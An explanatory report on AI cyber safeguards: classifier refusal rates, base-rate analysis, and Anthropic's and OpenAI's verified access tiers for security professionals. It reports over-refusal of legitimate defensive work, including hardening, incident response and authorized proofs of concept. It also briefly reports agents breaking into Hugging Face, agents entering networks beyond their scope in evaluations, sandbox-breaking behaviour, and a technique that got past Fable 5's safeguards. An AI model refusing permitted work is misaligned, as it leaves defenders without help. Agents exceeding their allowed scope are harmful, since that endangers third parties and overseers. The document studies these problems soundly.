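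According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. For most people this is better than an error message, but it may not help a penetration tester much, because Opus also has cyber safeguards. A help page from July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, listed exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive tools among the activities those models block by default.

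Classifiers now do nearly all the blocking in security work. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested seven closed models, whose parameters the public can't download, and found that the providers' filters and fallbacks accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals (99.5%). Classifiers account for a smaller share of refusals on general topics. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts that look harmful but aren't, a classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 from answering 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2% (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026).

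Classifiers can also act too late. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal. In eight cases, it had left a working exploit or demonstration of the flaw in its workspace before the refusal. Such a late refusal would leave a defender's job unfinished without keeping those files from an attacker.

A more basic problem is that it's often unclear from the text why someone is asking. Linder and colleagues asked three frontier models to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and delete the logs. They used two versions of the request that differed only in the introduction, and all three models refused one version and complied with the other.

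An admission of a crime in a request's introduction is good evidence of malicious intent, since an honest tester has no reason to write one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) accordingly bars any request with stated malicious intent, even from security professionals it has approved. But a criminal can leave the admission out, and the rest of the request may be exactly what a tester would write.

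### Anthropic's request categories

Anthropic has explained in unusual detail which requests it wants its classifiers to block. In July 2026 it described four categories for Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software, moving stolen data out of a network | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties, exploit development, privilege escalation, lateral movement | Blocked |
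| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Many requests allowed, but a large fraction blocked |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, incident response, analyzing malware | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic prohibits the first group because attackers gain far more from those activities than defenders do. It concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, including evasion and data exfiltration. The prohibition also blocks part of a red team's ordinary work.

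The second category covers nearly everything the insurer's tester does after reconnaissance. Anthropic blocked this category because the company did not yet have good enough controls on who gets access.

Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find, since refusing would do little to stop attackers. It aimed to block searches for very complex vulnerabilities that only top experts could otherwise find.

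Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe before the classifier lets it through. A wider margin catches more of the harmful requests that look nearly innocent. It also limits the damage from a jailbreak, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

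Anthropic has since relaxed the rules. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the next version is allowed to look for vulnerabilities, and that users of the coding tool Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that drop comes from allowing work that Fable 5 restricted, so it doesn't show that the classifiers got 60% better at recognizing defenders. Requests for penetration testing and exploits still go to Opus models. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

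### A base-rate example

Even an accurate classifier can block more defenders' requests than attackers' if defenders send far more of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer receives 1,000,000 security requests, 1% from attackers and the rest from defenders, and its classifier blocks 95% of attackers' requests and 5% of defenders'. It would block 9,500 requests from attackers and 49,500 from defenders.

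The classifier blocks 9,500 of the attackers' 10,000 requests and 49,500 of the defenders' 990,000. About 84% of the 59,000 blocked requests therefore come from defenders.

The real share of attackers is uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of requests from attackers | Attackers' requests blocked | Defenders' requests blocked | Share of blocks that hit defenders | Defenders blocked per attacker blocked |
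|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 32% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% | 5.2 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 98% | 53 |

A classifier can perform this well only if attackers and defenders tend to write different things. They do to some extent, because defenders ask for a lot of help with logs and patches that is no use to an attacker. But if the insurer's tester and a criminal send identical text in identical conversations, the classifier cannot tell them apart, and any rule that blocks 95% of the attackers who send that text will also block 95% of the defenders who send it.

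If everyone in the example sent the same text, the classifier would block 9,500 requests from attackers and 940,500 from defenders. Defenders' requests would make up 99% of those blocked, the same as their share of all requests. The developer could do equally well by blocking 95% of requests at random.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds that a blocked request came from an attacker equal the odds before the block multiplied by how many times likelier the classifier is to block an attacker's request than a defender's. In the original example, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the multiplier is 95 divided by 5, or 19, so the odds after a block are 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. When attackers and defenders send identical text, the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

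An average refusal rate can also hide how unevenly refusals fall on different groups of defenders. If penetration testers sent exactly 49,500 of the defenders' requests, the classifier could block all of those and no other defender's requests, and the developer could still truthfully report that the classifier blocks only 5% of defenders' requests.

### Measured refusals

Tests by Saebo and colleagues in November 2026 suggest that something like this happens with current models. They collected 430 tasks based on flaws in real software and hacking puzzles. For each task, they separately asked the models to find and explain a flaw, to produce a proof of concept (an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real), and to produce an exploit.

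Some proofs of concept are much more useful to an attacker than others, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4. An input that only crashes the program got a 1, and one that already runs an attacker's commands got a 4. Saebo and colleagues counted the requests for explanations and the 157 proofs rated 1 or 2 as safe. They counted the other 273 proofs and all the exploits as risky.

Five of the seven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every risky request. They also refused all 157 requests for safer proofs, and between 28% and 62% of safe requests overall. Astra refused only five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, so in practice its safeguards allowed explaining a flaw but blocked demonstrating it. That is bad for maintainers, who often need a file that triggers the flaw to check that a patch works. Opus 5.5 also refused nearly half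 of the requests for explanations.

The other two closed models sometimes helped with proofs, but their safeguards distinguished poorly between safer and riskier ones. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the safer proofs but only 76% of the riskier ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra refused about 4% of the safer proofs and 13% of the riskier ones. The riskier proofs are in fact more dangerous, at least near the top of the scale. When Saebo and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model proofs rated 4, it completed 26 of 27 exploits, up from 15 without the proofs.

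They also tested whether an explanation helps, and the results give honest testers little reason to offer one. On 50 of the tasks, they added one of four introductions, such as a statement that the user was testing a client's system with written authorization. Opus 5.5 then helped with fewer of the safe requests, between 37% and 51% depending on the introduction, compared with 53% without one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests, between 21% and 51%, compared with 54.5% without an introduction. The other three models in this test barely changed.

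These percentages describe kinds of requests, so they don't show how often defenders are refused at work. A typical security team spends much more time on logs and patches than on proofs of concept. Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once, and a different cutoff between safe and risky would change the results. The experts put a proof of concept on the same side of that cutoff in 82% of comparisons.

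*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined real defenders' prompts in 2,390 conversations from a US college competition where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. It found refusals in 12.2% of the conversations. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (changing settings to make a computer harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis.

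The models refused 30.5% of prompts with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Students who mentioned their authorization got refusals more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%), and the models refused half of the prompts that had both attack terms and a mention of authorization. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks, since attackers often make them too.

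To test this, the researchers removed the mentions of authorization from refused prompts and retried them, which lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. The drop may overstate the effect of removing those mentions, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it on a second attempt.

The reported refusal rates are probably too high as well. The software that counted refusals searched for set phrases, including "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. In a check of 200 answers, it counted 50% as refusals, while human judges counted 35%. The study also tested models from 2024, before developers added the strict cyber classifiers that now do most of the blocking. It is decent evidence that defenders' ordinary vocabulary can trigger refusals, but weak evidence of how often this happens today.

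Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks and triggers of the classifiers for biology and for attempts to copy the model, so it isn't a false refusal rate. It is also a share of all sessions, many of which had nothing to do with security.

### Complaints and warnings

The complaints about Fable 5 describe individual cases but can't be used to estimate how often problems occurred, because people who had no trouble had little reason to post about it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the model had rerouted his routine incident response and forensics work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so these reroutings were presumably mistakes or part of the safety margin. According to SC Media, public reports from researchers including Valentina Palmiotti,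 who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, seemed to confirm that Fable 5 blocked benign tasks.

A tester quoted by SecurityBrief UK found that terms like "CVEs", the standard identifiers for published flaws, often triggered the fallback. The tester also said Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but this appears to be the tester's misreading of the figure for sessions.

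In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a researcher describes how Claude Code blocked a request and displayed a message that it appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic approved the researcher for dual-use work a few days after they applied. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, which describes what a classifier can establish more fairly than the block message does.

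The most serious case came from Hugging Face. While its staff were responding to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, frontier models refused some critical defensive work, according to Saebo and colleagues. The staff switched to open-weight models running on their own machines. An hour's delay from a refusal could do much more harm while an intruder is still in the network than during a penetration test.

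OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would interrupt some legitimate work and said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. That is awkward for an autonomous testing agent, which may have nobody watching it. Astra's refusal of every proof of concept in November is better evidence of disruption to legitimate work than OpenAI's warning, which was a forecast.

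### Faked purposes and the cost of mistakes

The developers can reasonably reply to much of this that anyone can claim to be authorized, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did when it posed as a security firm. If claiming to have a contract were enough to get exploits, criminals would claim to have one. Linder and colleagues add that attackers can split an operation into small requests that each contribute little, and cite the same campaign as an example.

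They therefore propose judging a request only by its technical content and ignoring its stated purpose. Their experts consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do and how much skill the answer would replace. They weigh these against how much the answer would help a defender and how often defenders ask for it. Scanning a company's code for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing an exploit for each flaw contributes more, and searching the internet for targets and running the exploits against them is close to a complete attack.

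Such a policy would at least be consistent, and a tester would not be refused for mentioning her contract. But a tester and a criminal who sent the same request would get the same answer. The policy only helps a developer decide, for each kind of request, whether helping testers or stopping criminals matters more.

Whether blocking does more good than harm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the 1% example, the classifier blocks 5.2 defenders for every attacker, so blocking is worthwhile if helping an attacker once does more than 5.2 times as much harm as refusing a defender once. If attackers and defenders send identical text, helping an attacker must do more than 99 times as much harm.

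Suppose each refusal takes an hour of a defender's time, valued at the $60 a professional tester might charge. With the classifier in the example, blocking is then worthwhile if an attacker's average request leads to more than about $310 of damage. The threshold rises to $5,940 when testers and criminals word the request identically. An attack that takes 1,000 requests and does $1 million of damage averages $1,000 per request, which is enough to justify using the classifier but not blocking identically worded requests.

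Rare disasters can reverse the second result. If one attack in 100 did $1 billion of damage and the rest still did $1 million, the average would rise to about $11,000 per request, and blocking would do more good than harm even for identical text. Linder and colleagues make a similar point without these numbers: the benefits of helping defenders are spread over many people, while a small fraction of attacks does most of the harm. OpenAI's preference for blocking is understandable because its framework focuses on such attacks. However, the calculation holds only if a blocked attacker gives up. An attacker who can get the same help elsewhere does the damage anyway, and refusing defenders only wastes their time.

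A developer also has to decide whether a stricter setting is worth the extra refusals. If a wider safety margin raised the share of attackers' requests blocked from 95% to 99% and the share of defenders' requests blocked from 5% to 15%, it would block 400 more requests from attackers and 99,000 more from defenders. That is almost 250 defender requests for each additional attacker request, far worse than the average of 5.2 at the original setting.

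Strict blocking seems to work against attackers who use a model directly. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful help, although AISI had made progress towards one.

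Wrong approvals and wrong refusals can affect the developer differently from everyone else. A wrong refusal usually brings the developer only a complaint, but a wrong approval can stop its sales. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone until July 1 and lost nearly three weeks of sales.

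Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

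## Verified access tiers

A classifier can't distinguish between two people who send the same text, so some developers run trusted access programs, in which they check a customer's identity and line of work, then loosen the safeguards for that customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programs for security professionals. OpenAI's claim that the people it trusts won't cause severe harm depends on how well the checks work.

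Suppose 100,000 people want a developer's help with security work, and 1,000 of them are attackers. The developer's check approves 80% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers, or 79,200 defenders and 20 attackers. Attackers fall from one in 100 applicants to about one in 4,000 approved users. This works even if everyone words their requests identically, because the check uses information that isn't in the text of the requests.

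In the earlier calculation for identical requests, blocking everyone was worthwhile once an attacker's average request led to more than $5,940 of damage, if each refusal cost a defender $60. Among approved users, that threshold rises to about $238,000, assuming everyone sends the same number of requests. But the check also turns away 19,800 defenders, and the 20 attackers who pass get far more help than they would have otherwise.

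### OpenAI's program in 2026

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot program meant to reduce friction for honest users. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would face fewer blocks, and researchers who needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only program. OpenAI still prohibited all users from stealing data, making or deploying malware, and conducting destructive or unauthorized testing.

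In April, OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. Defenders could use it to examine compiled software for malware or flaws without the source code. Only vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers had access at first.

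GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answers differed between levels of access. When asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit on a live website. When GPT-5.5-Cyber was asked to do so, it wrote a program to attack the site and tried it on a local test server.

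OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI meant the June update to be more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners could use the update, and that OpenAI was talking with the US government about the model and future releases.

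In August, OpenAI introduced two access tiers within Daybreak, its cybersecurity program. Daybreak Blue removed the system that screens cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red gave access to models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI held back Astra's strongest cyber abilities at release and has been slower to loosen that model's safeguards. By late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI. Astra kept its standard safeguards under Blue unless the user belonged to an organization approved for Red, and GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users.

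GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, requires approval in addition to Red. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI started with a small number of customers.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. Users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex who sign in through ChatGPT also have to switch it on before making a request. To check that the access works, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests asking for the same React exploit and testing it only on the customer's own machine. A refusal may mean the account is set up incorrectly.

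### What the completion rates measure

When OpenAI launched the two tiers, it published its Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The rate covers requests involving exploit chains, login bypasses, privilege escalation and other advanced work.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
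| GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI defines "completion" as how often a model will respond to such requests, so it measures compliance rather than whether the exploits work. A model that willingly wrote useless exploits could still score well.

The models rank differently on OpenAI's tests of success. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym and at finding serious zero-days. But Sol under Blue did best on ExploitBench, the harder exploit test, at the usual limit of 300 turns. Sol also did better at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model's reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed. The two models are therefore much closer in ability than the 2% and 95% figures suggest. Sol evidently wrote exploits for the benchmark, so its refusals must depend partly on how a request is presented.

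Sol's two scores differ little because its training leads it to refuse 98% of these advanced requests even under Blue, which removes OpenAI's filters. This helps explain the finding by Saebo and colleagues that providers' filters accounted for nearly all refusals. A filter blocks a request before the model can answer, so some refusals attributed to filters might have happened anyway.

Blue can still be useful for the work OpenAI designed it for, which includes code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. The completion rate covers harder requests than most of those, and OpenAI didn't publish a similar rate for routine defensive work. OpenAI also wrote the test requests itself and didn't say how many there were, so the large gap between the tiers is more informative than the exact percentages.

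One of OpenAI's examples shows how much a Red approval can unlock. The request was for the full code of a tool that gets past the password prompts of Apple's Keychain and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Such cookies can let a thief into accounts where the victim is already logged in. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and so did Sol, with or without Blue. The request didn't mention a client or permission. Red teams and thieves might both need this tool, and once the model complies almost every time, keeping thieves out depends mostly on which customers OpenAI approves.

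### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's program has had three tiers since the October merger with Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, every tier includes the same models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, but the safeguards allow different requests in each tier. An independent researcher can therefore use Mythos for some work, whereas OpenAI generally reserves its specialized cyber models for organizations.

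*Defense Access* is for security teams, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and others who do defensive work. It covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a flaw is real. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the work they want to do.

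*Red Team Access* covers penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development, and is open only to organizations. Anthropic requires an established testing firm to have one credential in its own name, such as accreditation under Britain's CHECK scheme or credit for a recently published flaw. A small firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and two certified testers, plus a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. A company's in-house red team must document the company's security program, name its team and lead, and give evidence of the testers' skills.

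*Specialized Access* is for testing systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and interbank transfer systems. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test these systems and list what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. In October, Anthropic said that existing Glasswing members would move to this tier without a new review for current models.

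### The tiers side by side

| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults with an eligible paid plan, organizations, governments | Identity and a hardware security key for individuals; business verification and a suitability review for companies | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organizations; individuals only by exception | Separate eligibility decision, enforced single sign-on | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research |
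| GPT-6 Cyber | Organizations with Daybreak Red | Separate approval and security setup | Finding and confirming exploitable flaws, developing fixes |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Identity or business verification, multi-factor login, short-lived access keys | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Evidence of testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development |
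| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | The same security controls and more, proof of permission for critical systems, review with the US government | Offensive tests of critical infrastructure |

Some rules apply to all of a company's tiers:

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Always prohibited | Attacks with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission given; resale of access | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any stated malicious intent |
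| Data retention | Approval doesn't include zero data retention, which needs a separate arrangement | Required, unless the organization already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models |
| Work for clients | Not through ordinary access; OpenAI points to a partner program | Separate approval for each service or product |
| Loss of access | Individuals lose approval if their plan or account security no longer qualifies; other notices can concern policy violations | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations |

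OpenAI's ban on cyber abuse depends on intent and authorization, so the same method can be acceptable in one test and abuse in another. Anthropic also bans some acts that a client could lawfully approve. The insurer could authorize its tester in the contract to check whether a flood of traffic would take down its website, but the tester couldn't use Claude for this in any tier.

Data retention lets a developer look for misuse across many requests and investigate it afterwards. Anthropic also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Retention and review are awkward for penetration testers, whose records can contain a client's passwords and unfixed security flaws. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organizations keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI generally requires customers who use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention to set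 up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

A customer can also lose access without misusing anything. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected by the error. It apologized and invited the users to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. In Claude Console, Anthropic's interface for developers, an organization that exceeds its tier's user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

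### Testing for a client

The insurer's tester is an outside contractor, so Anthropic wants her firm to apply rather than the insurer. The firm would need Red Team Access and then a separate approval to use Claude in a managed service, where only the firm operates the model and the insurer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

If she works alone, applying as an individual won't help, because individuals can get only Defense Access. She would probably have to apply as a company that already has a public credential, such as credit for a recently published flaw. A small firm without one needs two certified testers, so she couldn't qualify that way.

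OpenAI's rules are harder to interpret. They permit tests of systems the customer doesn't own if the owner has explicitly agreed, and in June OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed penetration testing and red teaming among the authorized uses. But OpenAI's enterprise guide restricts Daybreak to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services". Read literally, the guide bars most hired testers from ordinary Daybreak access, though an insurer's own red team could qualify. A testing firm would have to try the partner program.

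### Identity and permission

Verification establishes who a customer is and, for the higher tiers, that the customer does real security work, but not that the owner of a particular system has agreed to an attack. Suppose Anthropic approves the tester's firm, and she asks Claude to help her log in to the car repair company's network with the password she found. Anthropic knows her employer and perhaps her certificates, but it doesn't know whether the repair company agreed.

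Both companies deal with this mostly by asking customers for promises. In-house and government red teams applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI uses what it calls legal attestations. These promises make it easier to remove dishonest customers and perhaps to sue them, but someone willing to break into a network is probably also willing to sign a false statement. A redacted contract from last year shows that an earlier client gave permission, but it is weak evidence that the next target has.

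The insurer's permission also expires after two weeks, while the tester's access to the model continues after the contract ends. A proper check would have to confirm permission for every job, and neither company's application steps include that.

OpenAI recognized the gap in May, when it wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. Identity checks address the first. The May example of an attack on a live website shows the other two are missing, since neither the request nor the published answer mentions the site's owner.

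OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, which should make it less likely to enter a stranger's network, as some agents did in the 2026 evaluations. But it takes the scope from its user, so it can't verify whether the owner of a listed system has agreed to the test.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

A criminal who can't pass a background check might steal or buy the account of someone who passed one. Accounts with more access are more valuable, so a program that gives approved users 95% compliance also gives thieves a reason to target them.

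OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key that nobody can copy. The key stops a criminal who tricks a tester into entering her password on a fake page, but not malware on her computer that uses a session she has already opened. By default, OpenAI accepts automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses, so stolen credentials shouldn't work from the thief's own network.

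Anthropic still lets Defense Access customers use API keys, which give programs access to an account, if the keys expire within seven days. Someone who stole a key could do a lot in a week, since GPT-6.2 Astra usually took over AISI's hardened network in less than a day. The remaining safeguards in Defense Access would have to stop the thief from getting help with a similar attack. Anthropic plans to stop allowing these keys on December 15, and already requires Red Team and Specialized customers to turn them off in Claude Console.

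Resale is harder to prevent technically, because a willing seller can hand over the physical key too. Both companies forbid it, and they can look for sudden changes in how an account is used that suggest someone else is using it. Anthropic's user caps also limit how many extra people a dishonest customer could add, and in the two higher tiers everyone added must belong to the team named in the application.

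An insider has a real identity and, usually, a real job. Background checks can find past crimes but can't predict a first one, and monitoring is least informative at a testing firm, where honest employees also write exploits and move through other people's networks. Identity checks still help, because the developer has a government ID and a record of requests for any insider who attacks someone. That should deter people who expect the police to act on the evidence, but it will deter an employee working for a foreign government much less.

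These weaknesses are a good reason to keep monitoring approved users. Verification still helps, because stealing an account or recruiting an employee takes more work and carries more risk than falsely claiming to have a contract.

### Independent and foreign researchers

The lower tiers are open to individuals, but much of the work that independent researchers do falls under the higher ones. Someone who needs an exploit to convince a skeptical maintainer would get little from Daybreak Blue with GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed only 2.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests. The later GPT-6 Sol may be better, but OpenAI doesn't report this measure for it in its Daybreak guides. Individuals normally can't apply for Red.

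Anthropic treats independent researchers somewhat better. It counts a bug bounty hunter's own research as internal use, which every tier covers. Defense Access allows a researcher to confirm a flaw, but not to develop exploits or offensive tools. If Guinchard is right that rewarding outside researchers is very cost-effective, excluding them from this work could be expensive.

Anthropic and OpenAI can reply that companies are easier to check and to hold responsible. A testing firm has a registration, clients and a reputation to lose, while a person applying alone may have only a passport. This is a reasonable basis for asking individuals for more evidence, but a weaker one for excluding them from the higher tier, since an experienced researcher can have a longer public record of reported flaws than a year-old firm with two certified employees.

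Whether researchers abroad get access can depend on things they don't control. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers the laws where an organization operates and the risk that a government could compel the organization to share its access or that capabilities could be diverted. It is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

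The 2025 espionage campaign gives this worry some basis, but restrictions based on location also block honest users. A flaw in a widely used library is equally dangerous wherever its discoverer lives, and a researcher who can't use the best model may find it later or not at all. Because the US government has a role in Specialized Access, an electric utility outside the US may also depend partly on US officials to test its own grid.

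### Large firms and open-source maintainers

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, but not the open-source projects they depend on, which lack corporate defense budgets. Independent maintainers then face a flood of automated discoveries without the same tools. O'Shei still considers a restricted release practical and welcomes the head start it gives defenders.

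The early membership of OpenAI's program fits this criticism. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies, of which eight were banks or investment firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, and the rest were technology and security companies. It is sensible to start with these customers because a successful attack on one of them could affect millions of people, but they could already afford good security.

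Access depends on more than payment. OpenAI says that a purchase or commercial agreement can't guarantee access to Daybreak, and an individual on Anthropic's basic paid plan can apply for Defense Access, although using Mythos on that plan costs extra. OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits to security teams. Early recipients included Trail of Bits and Calif, which work on open-source flaws. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* describes a later program that offers subsidized access to maintainers, nonprofits and critical infrastructure operators, though no applicant is guaranteed it.

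The paperwork and security controls give large firms a more persistent advantage. A bank already has single sign-on, managed devices, background checks and an annual report with a section on cybersecurity. A five-person testing firm may have to put much of this in place before it can qualify for Red Team Access. The controls make stolen accounts less likely, so it would be better to pay for small firms to meet them than to remove them.

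Maintainers seldom need a full exploit, so Defense Access or Blue may cover most of their work. The Glasswing results showed that they are short of time, so access to another model that finds flaws helps them only if it also saves them work.

### Private companies as judges

In April, OpenAI wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria and more automated checks. But OpenAI still sets the criteria for access to its models. One factor it now considers is an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to judge objectively and seems likely to favor well-known firms.

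Rejected applicants also have little recourse. If an individual fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and publishes a detailed list of acceptable evidence, so a testing firm has some idea of what to improve. Neither company's guide describes an appeal to anyone outside the company.

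As attackers get better tools, a company that can't use a leading model for defense may be at a real disadvantage. This weakens the argument that businesses routinely choose their customers and that rejected applicants keep the ordinary model, which was more convincing when the restricted models differed little from the public ones. Letting governments decide who gets access would bring more public accountability in some countries, but also more national favoritism. Specialized Access already gives the US government a role without publishing the standards it applies.

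Outsiders could judge the programs better if they knew how often the checks went wrong. OpenAI's figures of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams were its goal in April. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks. It says high demand is delaying Red Team answers, but not by how much. Neither company's program guide gives the number of applications or rejections, actual waiting times, or the number of approved accounts that someone later misused. These numbers are needed to replace the invented 80% and 2% in the example with real ones.

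## Other ways to separate defenders from attackers

A developer that checks the insurer's tester learns who she is and where she works, but not whether the owner of a particular network has agreed to an attack. One proposal is to check the target as well as the person. Others would change what the developer sells, when it releases a model or who approves users, and some would rewrite the capability thresholds.

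### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, coined the term "differential access" in *Asymmetry by Design*, a May 2025 report for AI developers. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarizes the idea as promoting access and adoption among defenders while limiting access to capabilities that could threaten national security. Identity checks are one way to do this, but IAPS also wants developers to identify and equip the defenders who would protect the most people, instead of only screening whoever applies.

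It describes three approaches, which get stricter as models become more capable:

- *Promote Access* suits low-risk models. The developer releases the model openly or encourages defenders to use it, for example with discounts.
- *Manage Access* gives different groups different abilities, depending on how far the developer trusts them and how much they need.
- *Deny by Default* gives the model to a handful of defenders. Others may get the results of its work without using it themselves.

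To choose between them, a developer first rates the model's skill. IAPS suggests AISI's scale, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The developer rates several areas separately, such as finding flaws and avoiding detection, and uses the highest score. It then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in open-source libraries, and rates the defenders who could help. A defender ranks higher if it can use the model securely and if many people depend on it. Higher-ranked defenders can get access to more dangerous models.

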